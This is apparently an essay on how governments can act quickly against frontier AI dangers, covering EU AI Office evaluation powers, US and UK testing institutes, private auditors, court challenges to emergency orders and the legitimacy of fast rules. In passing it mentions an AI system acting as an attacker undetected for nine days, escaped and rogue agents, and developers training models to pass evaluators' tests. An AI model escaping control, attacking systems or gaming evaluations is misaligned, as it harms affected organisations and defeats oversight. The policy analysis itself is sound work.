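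The AI Act's scientific panel gives the Commission outside experts who can evaluate models on its behalf, as well as send the alerts that can lead it to designate a model. Draft procedural rules published in March 2026 would let the Commission appoint panel members directly, without the open selection normally required, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. This could save weeks when a danger is urgent.

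The draft would also let the Commission demand, for its evaluators, a model's weights, source code and hosting systems, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. It could require the company to switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, so that the developer could not study the tests and train its model to pass them. The Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that employee access varies from company to company, and that providers would have no way to contest the terms before complying. The first objection has some merit, but a uniform list would soon go out of date as companies changed how they work.

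The draft lets the Commission collect information, and in urgent cases block a model from the market, before it opens formal proceedings. With these procedures set in advance, officials would not have to invent a process during an emergency.

By late November the Commission was still mostly asking questions. It had sent its first requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including their number and how much they had affected the EU. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the models itself.

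An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in the same newsletter, urged them to build that ability. Its signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, such as the computation they used and the results of their own tests. Since August, the AI Office has added channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for detection, because an engineer may know about an intrusion weeks before the company decides to report it.

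### The American and British testing bodies

CAISI has received $10 million from Congress in each of the last three fiscal years. Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan. The House science committee has approved a bill that would make the center permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at the hearing with Kratsios that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reports.

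Besides its money problems, the center has lacked stable leadership. The White House forced out a new director in April within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). (The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Former officials told the news agency that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

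In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models for the government. Secrecy may be sensible for a finding that would help attackers, but it prevents state officials, foreign governments and companies that use the models from preparing for what the tests reveal.

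Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which would investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Of anything in the three places, that unit is the closest to an emergency service for AI, but the announcement doesn't specify when it will be ready or what it can order a company to do.

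| | EU AI Office | US CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including about 36 to 38 on model safety | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million |
| Access to models | The Commission can demand it | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
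| Power over a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it and impose fines | None of its own | None |

AISI shows that a body without legal power can still find problems. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, so its findings can quickly reach people with authority.

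AISI depends on access that others can withdraw. ITPro reports that AISI has "once again" been given major US models before release, which implies that access had been interrupted. The evaluations resumed after work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI could not compel a developer to grant access or act on a serious finding. Polo criticised the government's October plans for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

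The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. It proposes that CAISI review models and that the export bureau be able to restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. It would also base reviews on criteria that do not depend on what companies volunteer. Dividing the roles this way would have helped in June, when the officials who made the decision had no duty to consult the testers. Companies would still have a reason to withhold information, since a bad CAISI finding could lead straight to a restriction. Mandatory access, like the Commission's, is the more reliable solution.

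### Borrowing capacity from private evaluators

Governments can also rely on private testers. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to work faster on both. They must publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

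Even on the faster schedule, about eight months will pass between SB 813 becoming law and the publication of the criteria. That is enough time for two doublings, at four months each, before any organisation can apply. Private evaluators can still save time overall, because a state can recognise an experienced team faster than it can hire and train its own.

The arrangement's main weakness is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them. A commercial auditor with fewer other sources of income would presumably feel more pressure than METR, a nonprofit with a strong reputation.

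Newsom's experts proposed that the state license auditors, with the power to revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies. This seems more important than licensing, because an auditor has less reason to please a developer if the state will assign its next job. The experts would also require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use, Random Lengths News reports. These changes, and the shutdown power the experts recommended, need new legislation, which members can introduce from 7 December.

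Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices for long periods. In September, Anthropic promised to accept them and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. California's executive order had asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to accept them. An evaluator with access to internal records might notice an escaped agent much sooner than an outside official waiting for a report.

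The evaluator must also be free to share its findings with the government if the government is to benefit. The Associated Press notes that under voluntary agreements, companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the key evidence in METR's report. A law could guarantee access to specified records, let the evaluator report urgent dangers directly to officials, and prevent the company from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

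The EU's draft rules treat independence more strictly. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission would have to check for shared ownership, staff or resources, and for contracts between the expert and the provider in the previous 12 months. An evaluator who had recently worked inside Anthropic might therefore struggle to qualify to examine Claude for the Commission, despite knowing it better than almost anyone else. Only a few organisations can test frontier models, so strict rules could leave the Commission with too few candidates in an emergency. It could reduce that risk by training members of the scientific panel on the necessary tests beforehand.

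Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Transformer describes it, a frontier company would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The government would still need officials who can understand the audit and decide how to respond. Without them, a serious warning could go unread.

### Plans and exercises

Published plans for AI emergencies mostly describe what governments should do and offer little evidence about what works. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how the US government would cope with three scenarios: a model escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The third scenario resembles the Fable 5 case, which concerned cyberattacks rather than biological weapons. In both, a public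 model's safeguards fail and officials must judge how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies in general. These bodies would monitor AI capabilities continuously, decide in advance which findings would trigger stricter controls, and review incidents and near misses every three or six months. At the four-month doubling rate, about three-quarters of a doubling would occur between quarterly reviews, so they would be frequent enough to catch most changes. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework.

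In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include government capacity among seven areas where they think the United States should prepare for AI that automates AI research. They are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would have little downside or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appeared. Hiring evaluators fits that test well because, even without an emergency, they could check companies' claims and find ordinary security flaws.

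Exercises can reveal problems that a written plan misses, such as an official with no deputy or a company with no emergency contact. In June and September 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency and say what they would do at each stage. The agency used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, which gives companies checklists for sharing information about incidents and explains how the agency will use that information.

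The playbook relies on voluntary sharing and deals mainly with AI systems as targets of attack. In the Hugging Face case, an AI system was the attacker, and its developer did not know for nine days. A more useful exercise now would start with a victim's report and no known culprit. Officials would find out which company's model was responsible, get access to it, decide whether to restrict it, and warn other countries, while an observer recorded how long each step took.

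## How courts could block or undo fast rules

A company can ask a court to set aside an emergency order it has received or a new threshold that places extra duties on it. Judges then consider whether the legislature was allowed to hand over the power, whether the official stayed within it, and whether the procedure was fair.

How long a successful court challenge delays the government depends on the legal grounds. If the legislature could not delegate the power, every measure based on it is at risk, and the government needs a new law. If an official exceeded a valid power, the government loses that measure but can still use the power. If only the procedure was unfair, officials can usually make the same decision again with a fair procedure, which may take weeks instead of years.

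### What the EU legislature must keep for itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to amend or supplement "non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Parliament and the Council cannot delegate power over the essential elements.

The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2012. The Council had used a power in the EU's border code to adopt rules for sea patrols, which let border guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules. It held that judges must decide what is essential on objective grounds, and that a provision is likely to be essential if it requires political choices between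 conflicting interests, or if it interferes with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature has to be involved.

The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to Article 290. The Court also left the annulled rules in force until the legislature replaced them in May 2014, so a defeat in the EU courts need not leave a gap in the law.

### Would a changed compute threshold survive?

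Suppose the Commission raised the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Article 51 expressly lets it amend the number to reflect the state of the art, without limiting the size of the change. An opponent could still argue that the number is essential, because it decides which companies have costly duties and because governments have disagreed about it for political reasons.

The Commission could make a good case that the legislature already made the main political choice when it put extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities. The threshold only creates a presumption about which models have those capabilities. A provider can dispute that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would still cover some of the largest models. EU judges also normally give the Commission considerable freedom on complex technical questions,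 so they would probably uphold a tenfold increase based on evidence about algorithms, hardware and capabilities. The increase would be easier to challenge if the Commission justified it mainly as relief for French and German companies, because the power to change the threshold exists to keep up with technology.

Replacing training compute with another measure would be much riskier. The Commission may "amend" the thresholds and "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators, and the Court treats these as different powers. In 2016, in *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14), it annulled a delegated act on infrastructure funding because the Commission had used a power to supplement a law to change the law's own text. By that logic, the Commission could add inference compute as a further indicator but could not replace the training threshold with it.

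A court can annul a rule because of how it measures something. In 2013 the European Commission adopted a regulation that based vacuum cleaners' energy labels on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that the underlying directive required labels to reflect energy consumption during use. The Court of Justice agreed in 2017 that the tests had to be as close as possible to real conditions, and the EU's General Court annulled the regulation in November 2018, more than five years after the Commission adopted it. An AI company could make the same argument against a benchmark that has little to do with the capabilities the Act is meant to cover.

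No court has yet ruled on the limits of Article 51, so the table gives predictions based on these cases.

| Change made by delegated act | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Probably lawful | The Act allows amendments, and some of the largest models stay covered |
| Lower it to 10^24 FLOP | Probably lawful with good evidence | Better algorithms could justify it, but it would burden more companies |
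| Raise it to 10^30 FLOP | Probably unlawful | No existing model would reach it, so the presumption would disappear in practice |
| Add inference compute or a capability test as an indicator | Probably lawful | The Act allows the Commission to supplement the indicators |
| Replace training compute altogether | Probably unlawful | This would remove a test that the legislature chose |

### Who can sue in the EU, and when

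Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state, Parliament or the Council to challenge a delegated act without showing that the act harmed it. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, such as an order to withdraw a model. It can challenge a general rule only if the rule concerns it directly and either needs no further implementing measures or singles the company out.

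If a lower threshold brought a provider under the extra duties, the provider would have a strong claim to be directly concerned. The Commission might argue that the provider should wait until officials reject its attempt to rebut the presumption, and then challenge that decision. A safety organisation that opposed a higher threshold would probably have no right to sue, because the change would not affect its own legal position. It would have to persuade a member state or Parliament to bring the case.

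The basic deadline for suing is two months from publication or notification, with a short extension under the court's rules. A lawsuit does not itself suspend the measure. A judge can suspend it, but the applicant must show a serious argument and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept purely financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The Commission could therefore usually enforce a new threshold or an Article 93 order during the years a case might take.

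Courts can also order the Commission to stop delaying. Under Article 265, a member state or EU institution can sue it for failing to act. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones, and won in December 2015. The Commission still took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria for the products at issue. A similar case over the compute threshold would be harder to win, because the AI Act requires the Commission to act "when necessary" and sets no deadline.

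### American laws that wait for a finding

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but Congress can pass a law whose effect depends on a later finding by the executive. The Supreme Court upheld such a law, the Tariff Act of 1890, in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Act let sugar, coffee, hides and some other goods enter duty-free, but the President had to suspend this exemption for any country exporting them that he found imposed unreasonable duties on American products. Rates already set in the Act would then apply. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and the President only determined whether the event it described had occurred.

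A standby rule for AI could work the same way. If Congress set out the obligations in full and told an official to activate them when a model passed a defined test, the official would have less discretion than the President had in 1890. The courts would probably accept this delegation even if the test was technically poor, though a company could still dispute the test result.

In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President raise or lower import duties by up to 50%, after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, to equalise production costs at home and abroad. The case concerned an increase in the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. The Court reasoned that Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. The same reasoning supports a power to update a compute threshold, particularly if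 the statute states the threshold's purpose and limits how far it can move.

The Supreme Court has used this test to strike down delegations only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it kept the test by six votes to three. The case was about charges that telecommunications companies pay to subsidise phone and internet services for poor and rural users, among others. The majority asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The requirement that the charges be "sufficient" for the programme met the test because it set a minimum and a maximum. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power should pass easily because it specifies numbers for deaths and damage.

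The ruling also supports a role for private evaluators. A private company calculates the programme's expected costs, and its figures take effect unless the Federal Communications Commission acts within 14 days. The Court accepted this arrangement because the commission kept final authority. A standby rule could likewise let an independent evaluator's result trigger costly duties after 21 days unless an official rejected it. If no official could overrule the result, a court would be more likely to object that Congress had handed government power to a private body.

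### Temporary powers and the drug-scheduling case

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the closest precedent for an emergency power over AI, because it concerned a law that addressed a similar problem. Adding a dangerous new drug to the list of controlled substances typically took six to 12 months. Chemists used that time to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly from banned drugs in composition but had similar effects. Congress therefore let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

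Before temporarily banning a drug, the Attorney General had to consider its history of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health. The Attorney General also had to publish a notice 30 days in advance and consult the health department. The ban lasted a year and could be extended by six months. (Congress has since lengthened both periods.) The Court unanimously held that these limits were specific enough, even though breaking a temporary ban was a crime.

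The statute also prevented people from challenging a temporary ban directly. The Court accepted this partly because a defendant could still argue in a criminal trial that the ban was unlawful. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits review of a 45-day provisional order, but this safeguard would protect an AI company less. The company would have to disobey the order, and risk penalties of $10 million a day, before it could argue that the order was unlawful.

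State courts can be stricter. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the state's 1945 emergency law because it gave legislative power to the governor, who could issue any order she considered reasonable or necessary. The majority also objected to the law's lack of a time limit. A law giving a governor power over AI would be more likely to survive in court if it included narrow criteria and an expiry date.

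### When an old law is too small for a new danger

Even when Congress may delegate a power, a court can block an official from using more of it than Congress gave. This is the main risk when governments adapt old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance.

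In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an emergency rule. When workers face a "grave danger", the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue a temporary workplace standard without first inviting comments. In November 2021, after about eight weeks of drafting, it used this power to require about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests and wear masks. The Court suspended the rule on 13 January 2022, ten weeks after publication, and the agency withdrew it that month. The majority held that Congress had authorised rules on workplace hazards, not on a danger that people also faced at home, at school and at sports events.

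On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal money. The health department had express power to set conditions protecting those facilities' patients. Both agencies were acting quickly in the same pandemic, so the outcomes differed because of how well each statute fitted the measure.

The Fable 5 order would be vulnerable on this ground, because Commerce used a law about exports to impose conditions that shut down a domestic service. The government could reply that the order concerned only two models and foreign users. A court might still look at the power Commerce claimed, which could reach nearly any AI service that foreigners use.

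*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would make the government's position harder to defend. Before it, courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now judges must decide for themselves what the statute means, so they would not have to accept Commerce's view that letting a foreigner use a model is an export. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and courts must respect the agency's choice if it stays within the limits of that authority and gives good reasons. An AI law could do this by clearly authorising an agency to update the definition of a "covered model".

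The Supreme Court also ruled against emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). President Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it, while the other three relied only on ordinary statutory interpretation.

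The ruling leaves intact the President's power to impose sanctions under the act, but it would weaken an argument that the word "regulate" gives the President a general power to license AI models. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year before the Court ruled, although a lower court had ruled against them in May 2025. An unlawful emergency measure can thus stay in force much longer than the emergency measures proposed for AI would.

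Export law exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review, a protection the tariffs did not have. A company could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had plainly acted outside its powers, but the Supreme Court described the second route as very narrow in *NRC v. Texas* (2025).

### Skipping public comment

A federal agency can issue a general rule without inviting public comment if it has "good cause" to find that the usual procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must state its finding and reasons in the rule. This exception matters mainly for thresholds and standards. An order to one named company is normally not a rule, so the comment procedure does not apply.

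In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the government had good cause for its rules on revoking the licences of pilots it considered security threats. The danger of another attack like those of September 2001 justified immediate action. But in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court struck down an interim rule that let a truck-engine manufacturer pay penalties and keep selling engines that did not meet a pollution standard. The rule helped one company out of a problem it had created and did not prevent any imminent danger to the public.

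These cases suggest that an agency could lower an AI threshold at once if tests had just shown a serious danger in smaller models. It would have much more trouble raising a threshold at once if its reason was that companies found the old one expensive.

The agency would also have to act as though the matter was urgent. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court accepted that the health department had needed two months to write a 73-page rule, because the department wanted it in place before the winter. If an AI agency knew about a danger for a year and then claimed it had no time for comments, judges would probably ask why it had waited. They would be less likely to ask this if the agency had drafted most of the rule in advance.

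### When the company must get a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what process is due by weighing the private interest; the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Normally the government must give notice and hear objections before it acts.

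In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld inspectors' power to close a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. It did so because the law gave inspectors clear standards and mine owners a prompt hearing afterwards. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days.

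The AI Kill Switch Act's five-day deadline for reconsidering an order is similar. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day deadline is harder to defend when a leading product is offline, although the company normally gets notice beforehand under that bill. EU courts make a comparable distinction for asset freezes. Officials can impose the first freeze without warning, because the owner might otherwise move the money, but they must disclose their evidence before renewing it.

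In August, the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered the need for advance notice in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The lower court had treated any failure to hear Hesai first as harmless, but the appeals court disagreed. According to a California judgment issued nine days later, the appeals court's decision requires the government to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it intends to use, and allow at least a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency that goes beyond a general reference to national security.

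### Free speech and AI models

A developer might also argue that an order to withdraw a model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts have often treated computer code as speech, but they still allow some regulation of it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed.

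The law is less settled on whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected. Users might also claim a right to receive the answers. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law that could shut down TikTok in the United States burdened speech, but upheld it because protecting users' data from China was a strong reason for the law and unrelated to the content of the speech.

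Courts are more likely to uphold an AI order that targets a function, such as breaking into hospital systems, than one that targets a model's political answers, which they would probably strike down. The government's reason for the order also matters, because officials cannot legally punish a company for its public statements. That was a central issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

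### Two courts and one blacklisted company

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

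Both cases began on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results at every stage. The dates in the table come from the judgments and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Stage | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Request for temporary relief | 9 March | 11 March |
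| Decision on that request | Granted on 26 March, after 17 days | Refused on 8 April, after 28 days |
| Judgment | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Time from lawsuit to judgment | 171 days | 200 days |

If the task horizon doubles every four months, these judgments took about 1.4 and 1.6 doublings, even though both courts handled the case faster than usual. Temporary relief took less than a quarter of a doubling, which is quick for a court but slow compared with an emergency order. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days. A court moving at the Californian speed would have ruled on temporary relief one day before the government withdrew them, and a court moving at the other court's speed would have ruled ten days after.

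In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused temporary relief without deciding whether the designation was lawful. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover, but it gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during an active conflict than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A developer with a good legal argument could therefore still fail to get an AI emergency order suspended if the government describes a serious enough danger.

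In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. Some of the officials' concerns were also mistaken. In a four-page memorandum, its only analysis, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government ultimately did not dispute this. A short exchange of letters in February could have corrected the error.

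The procedural faults were just as basic. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain this to congressional committees. He asserted that none was, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary, but the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Judge Lin contrasted this with a Supreme Court case in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a decision.

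The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought the statute depended on what a supplier did, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress meant, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

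The judges also disagreed about missed procedures. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as finding the shortcomings harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Judge Lin had refused to assume this. Her approach gives officials a stronger reason to follow the procedure, because otherwise an official set on a decision could skip every hearing and then cite his own resolve as proof that a hearing would have made no difference.

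Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will grant it, because the court reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by late November. Until it decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. The government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's judgment (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

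This dispute was about buying AI, where the government has more freedom than when it regulates what a company sells to the public. The D.C. Circuit's deference may therefore not extend to an order that takes a model away from everyone. Judge Lin's findings on retaliation and missing reasons apply more easily to such an order, although an appeals court may still reject them.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

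Legislators can avoid many of these problems when they write the statute. The table gives rough estimates of how much each choice would delay an urgent order, assuming officials have prepared templates and know whom to call.

| Drafting choice | Problem it reduces | Time added to an urgent order |
|---|---|---|
| Name the power explicitly, such as suspending access to an AI model | Major questions; disputes over old statutes | None |
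| State the criteria and the purpose | Excessive delegation; arbitrary use | None if evidence is ready; one to two weeks if a model needs standard tests |
| Require written findings, including why a milder measure would not work | Missing reasons; pretext | A few hours to two days |
| Give the company notice and a short time to reply | Due process; factual mistakes | About 24 hours, or none if it replies after the order |
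| Guarantee prompt court review | Due process; long mistaken orders | None if review comes afterwards; one to several days if a judge must approve first |
| Limit the order to 30 or 45 days | Excessive delegation; emergencies that never end | None at first; staff time for each renewal |

An explicit power is the best option, because legislators do the extra work before the emergency. Courts could still block a badly reasoned order, but the government would not have to argue over whether using a model is an export. Congress should also make clear that officials cannot avoid the new power's safeguards by relying on export law instead.

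Written findings take little work to prepare. A finding can be two pages long if it identifies the danger, the evidence, the alternatives and the reason for urgency. The official named in the statute should issue it before any public announcement. Officials should also record what they do not know, because a court is more likely to forgive stated uncertainty than a confident claim that turns out to be false.

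Prompt review needs a deadline for the court as well as for the company. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that the statute behind the Washington case gives a company 60 days to file a petition. Anthropic filed within five days of the notice, so most of the delay came from the court's timetable. If a court had to decide on temporary relief from a 30-day order within seven days, its decision could still affect more than three weeks of the order. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the review would come before the order.

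Taking two days to write a finding and hear the company's reply would use less than 2% of a four-month doubling time. In California, the designation was blocked for 154 days between the first injunction and the judgment. If a court defeat delays the government that long, two days of preparation save time on average when they reduce the chance of defeat by more than 2/154, or about 1.3 percentage points. This calculation treats every day as equally valuable, which is wrong if an attack may be imminent. For that case, the statute should let officials act at once and give them 48 hours to complete the finding and hear the company. The order should lapse if they miss the deadline.

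## Whether faster rules are less legitimate

Every court might uphold a statute that lets officials act at once and explain themselves within 48 hours, and many people might still think it a bad way to govern. A measure is legal if it complies with the law, and legitimate if the people it binds or protects have good reason to accept it, including those who would have chosen differently. A measure can be one without the other. The Commerce Department had a plausible legal basis for restricting Fable 5, but it published no evidence and held no hearing. An agency could also consult the public for two years, adopt a popular rule, and then lose in court because the legislature never gave it the power to do so.

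People who call a fast AI rule illegitimate usually mean it lacks at least one of five things. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Element | What it requires | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent through elected bodies | A legislature granted the power and can take it back | Months or years, but before the event |
| Public reasons | Officials publish why they acted | Hours to days |
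| A chance to be heard | People affected can object, and officials must consider what they say | About a day for one company, weeks for the public |
| Equal treatment | Developers in the same position face the same rule | Almost none once criteria exist |
| A way to contest the decision | Somebody independent can overturn it | None beforehand if review follows the decision |

Of the steps that make a rule legitimate, only legislation and public consultation take weeks or longer. The need for speed can therefore explain why a government skips those two, but not why it hides its reasons or briefs some companies and not others.

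### The argument from deliberation

The general objection to fast rules runs as follows:

1. A binding rule is legitimate only if people have had a proper chance to deliberate about it.
2. Deliberation takes time.
3. Delegated powers, emergency orders and standby rules remove that time.
4. These mechanisms therefore make rules less legitimate.

There is a good case that legitimacy needs deliberation. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that public participation makes decisions better as well as easier to accept, because the people affected by a rule often know things that officials don't. The usual reply is that deliberation can follow the decision. For example, officials could suspend a model immediately, and a court, a legislative committee and the public could examine the suspension over the next month. This works if a mistaken order does little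 lasting harm, but a small company could lose its customers in that month. Officials who have already acted in public also have a reason to defend the decision, and a court reviews whether the order was lawful, not whether the public would have wanted it.

Deliberation takes time, but legislatures spend much of a bill's life waiting and bargaining, and can move much faster on a narrow law, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act in 2026. Some researchers want to speed up deliberation itself. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes quickly. They propose recording what people value and why, so that institutions can apply values the public has already endorsed to situations nobody has voted on. In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would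 focus on in making it. This question filters out slogans and leaves criteria that people with opposed politics may share.

Edelman and his co-authors concede that such methods are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples. Even if officials used a good method to learn what people value, they would still have to decide how those values apply to a particular model, and citizens who answered an interview question last year would not have agreed to that decision.

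Several of the mechanisms move deliberation earlier, so the weakest premise is that they remove time for it. A legislature can debate the duties in a standby rule for as long as it likes before anything triggers them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI, starts from the dilemma that regulating too much could stifle AI's benefits while regulating too little could be disastrous. It recommends acting now to build the government's ability to respond, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and secure information sharing, without creating large barriers to innovation. Legislators can settle all of that through the ordinary legislative process. They can also keep a veto, as the European Parliament and the Council have over any change to the compute threshold.

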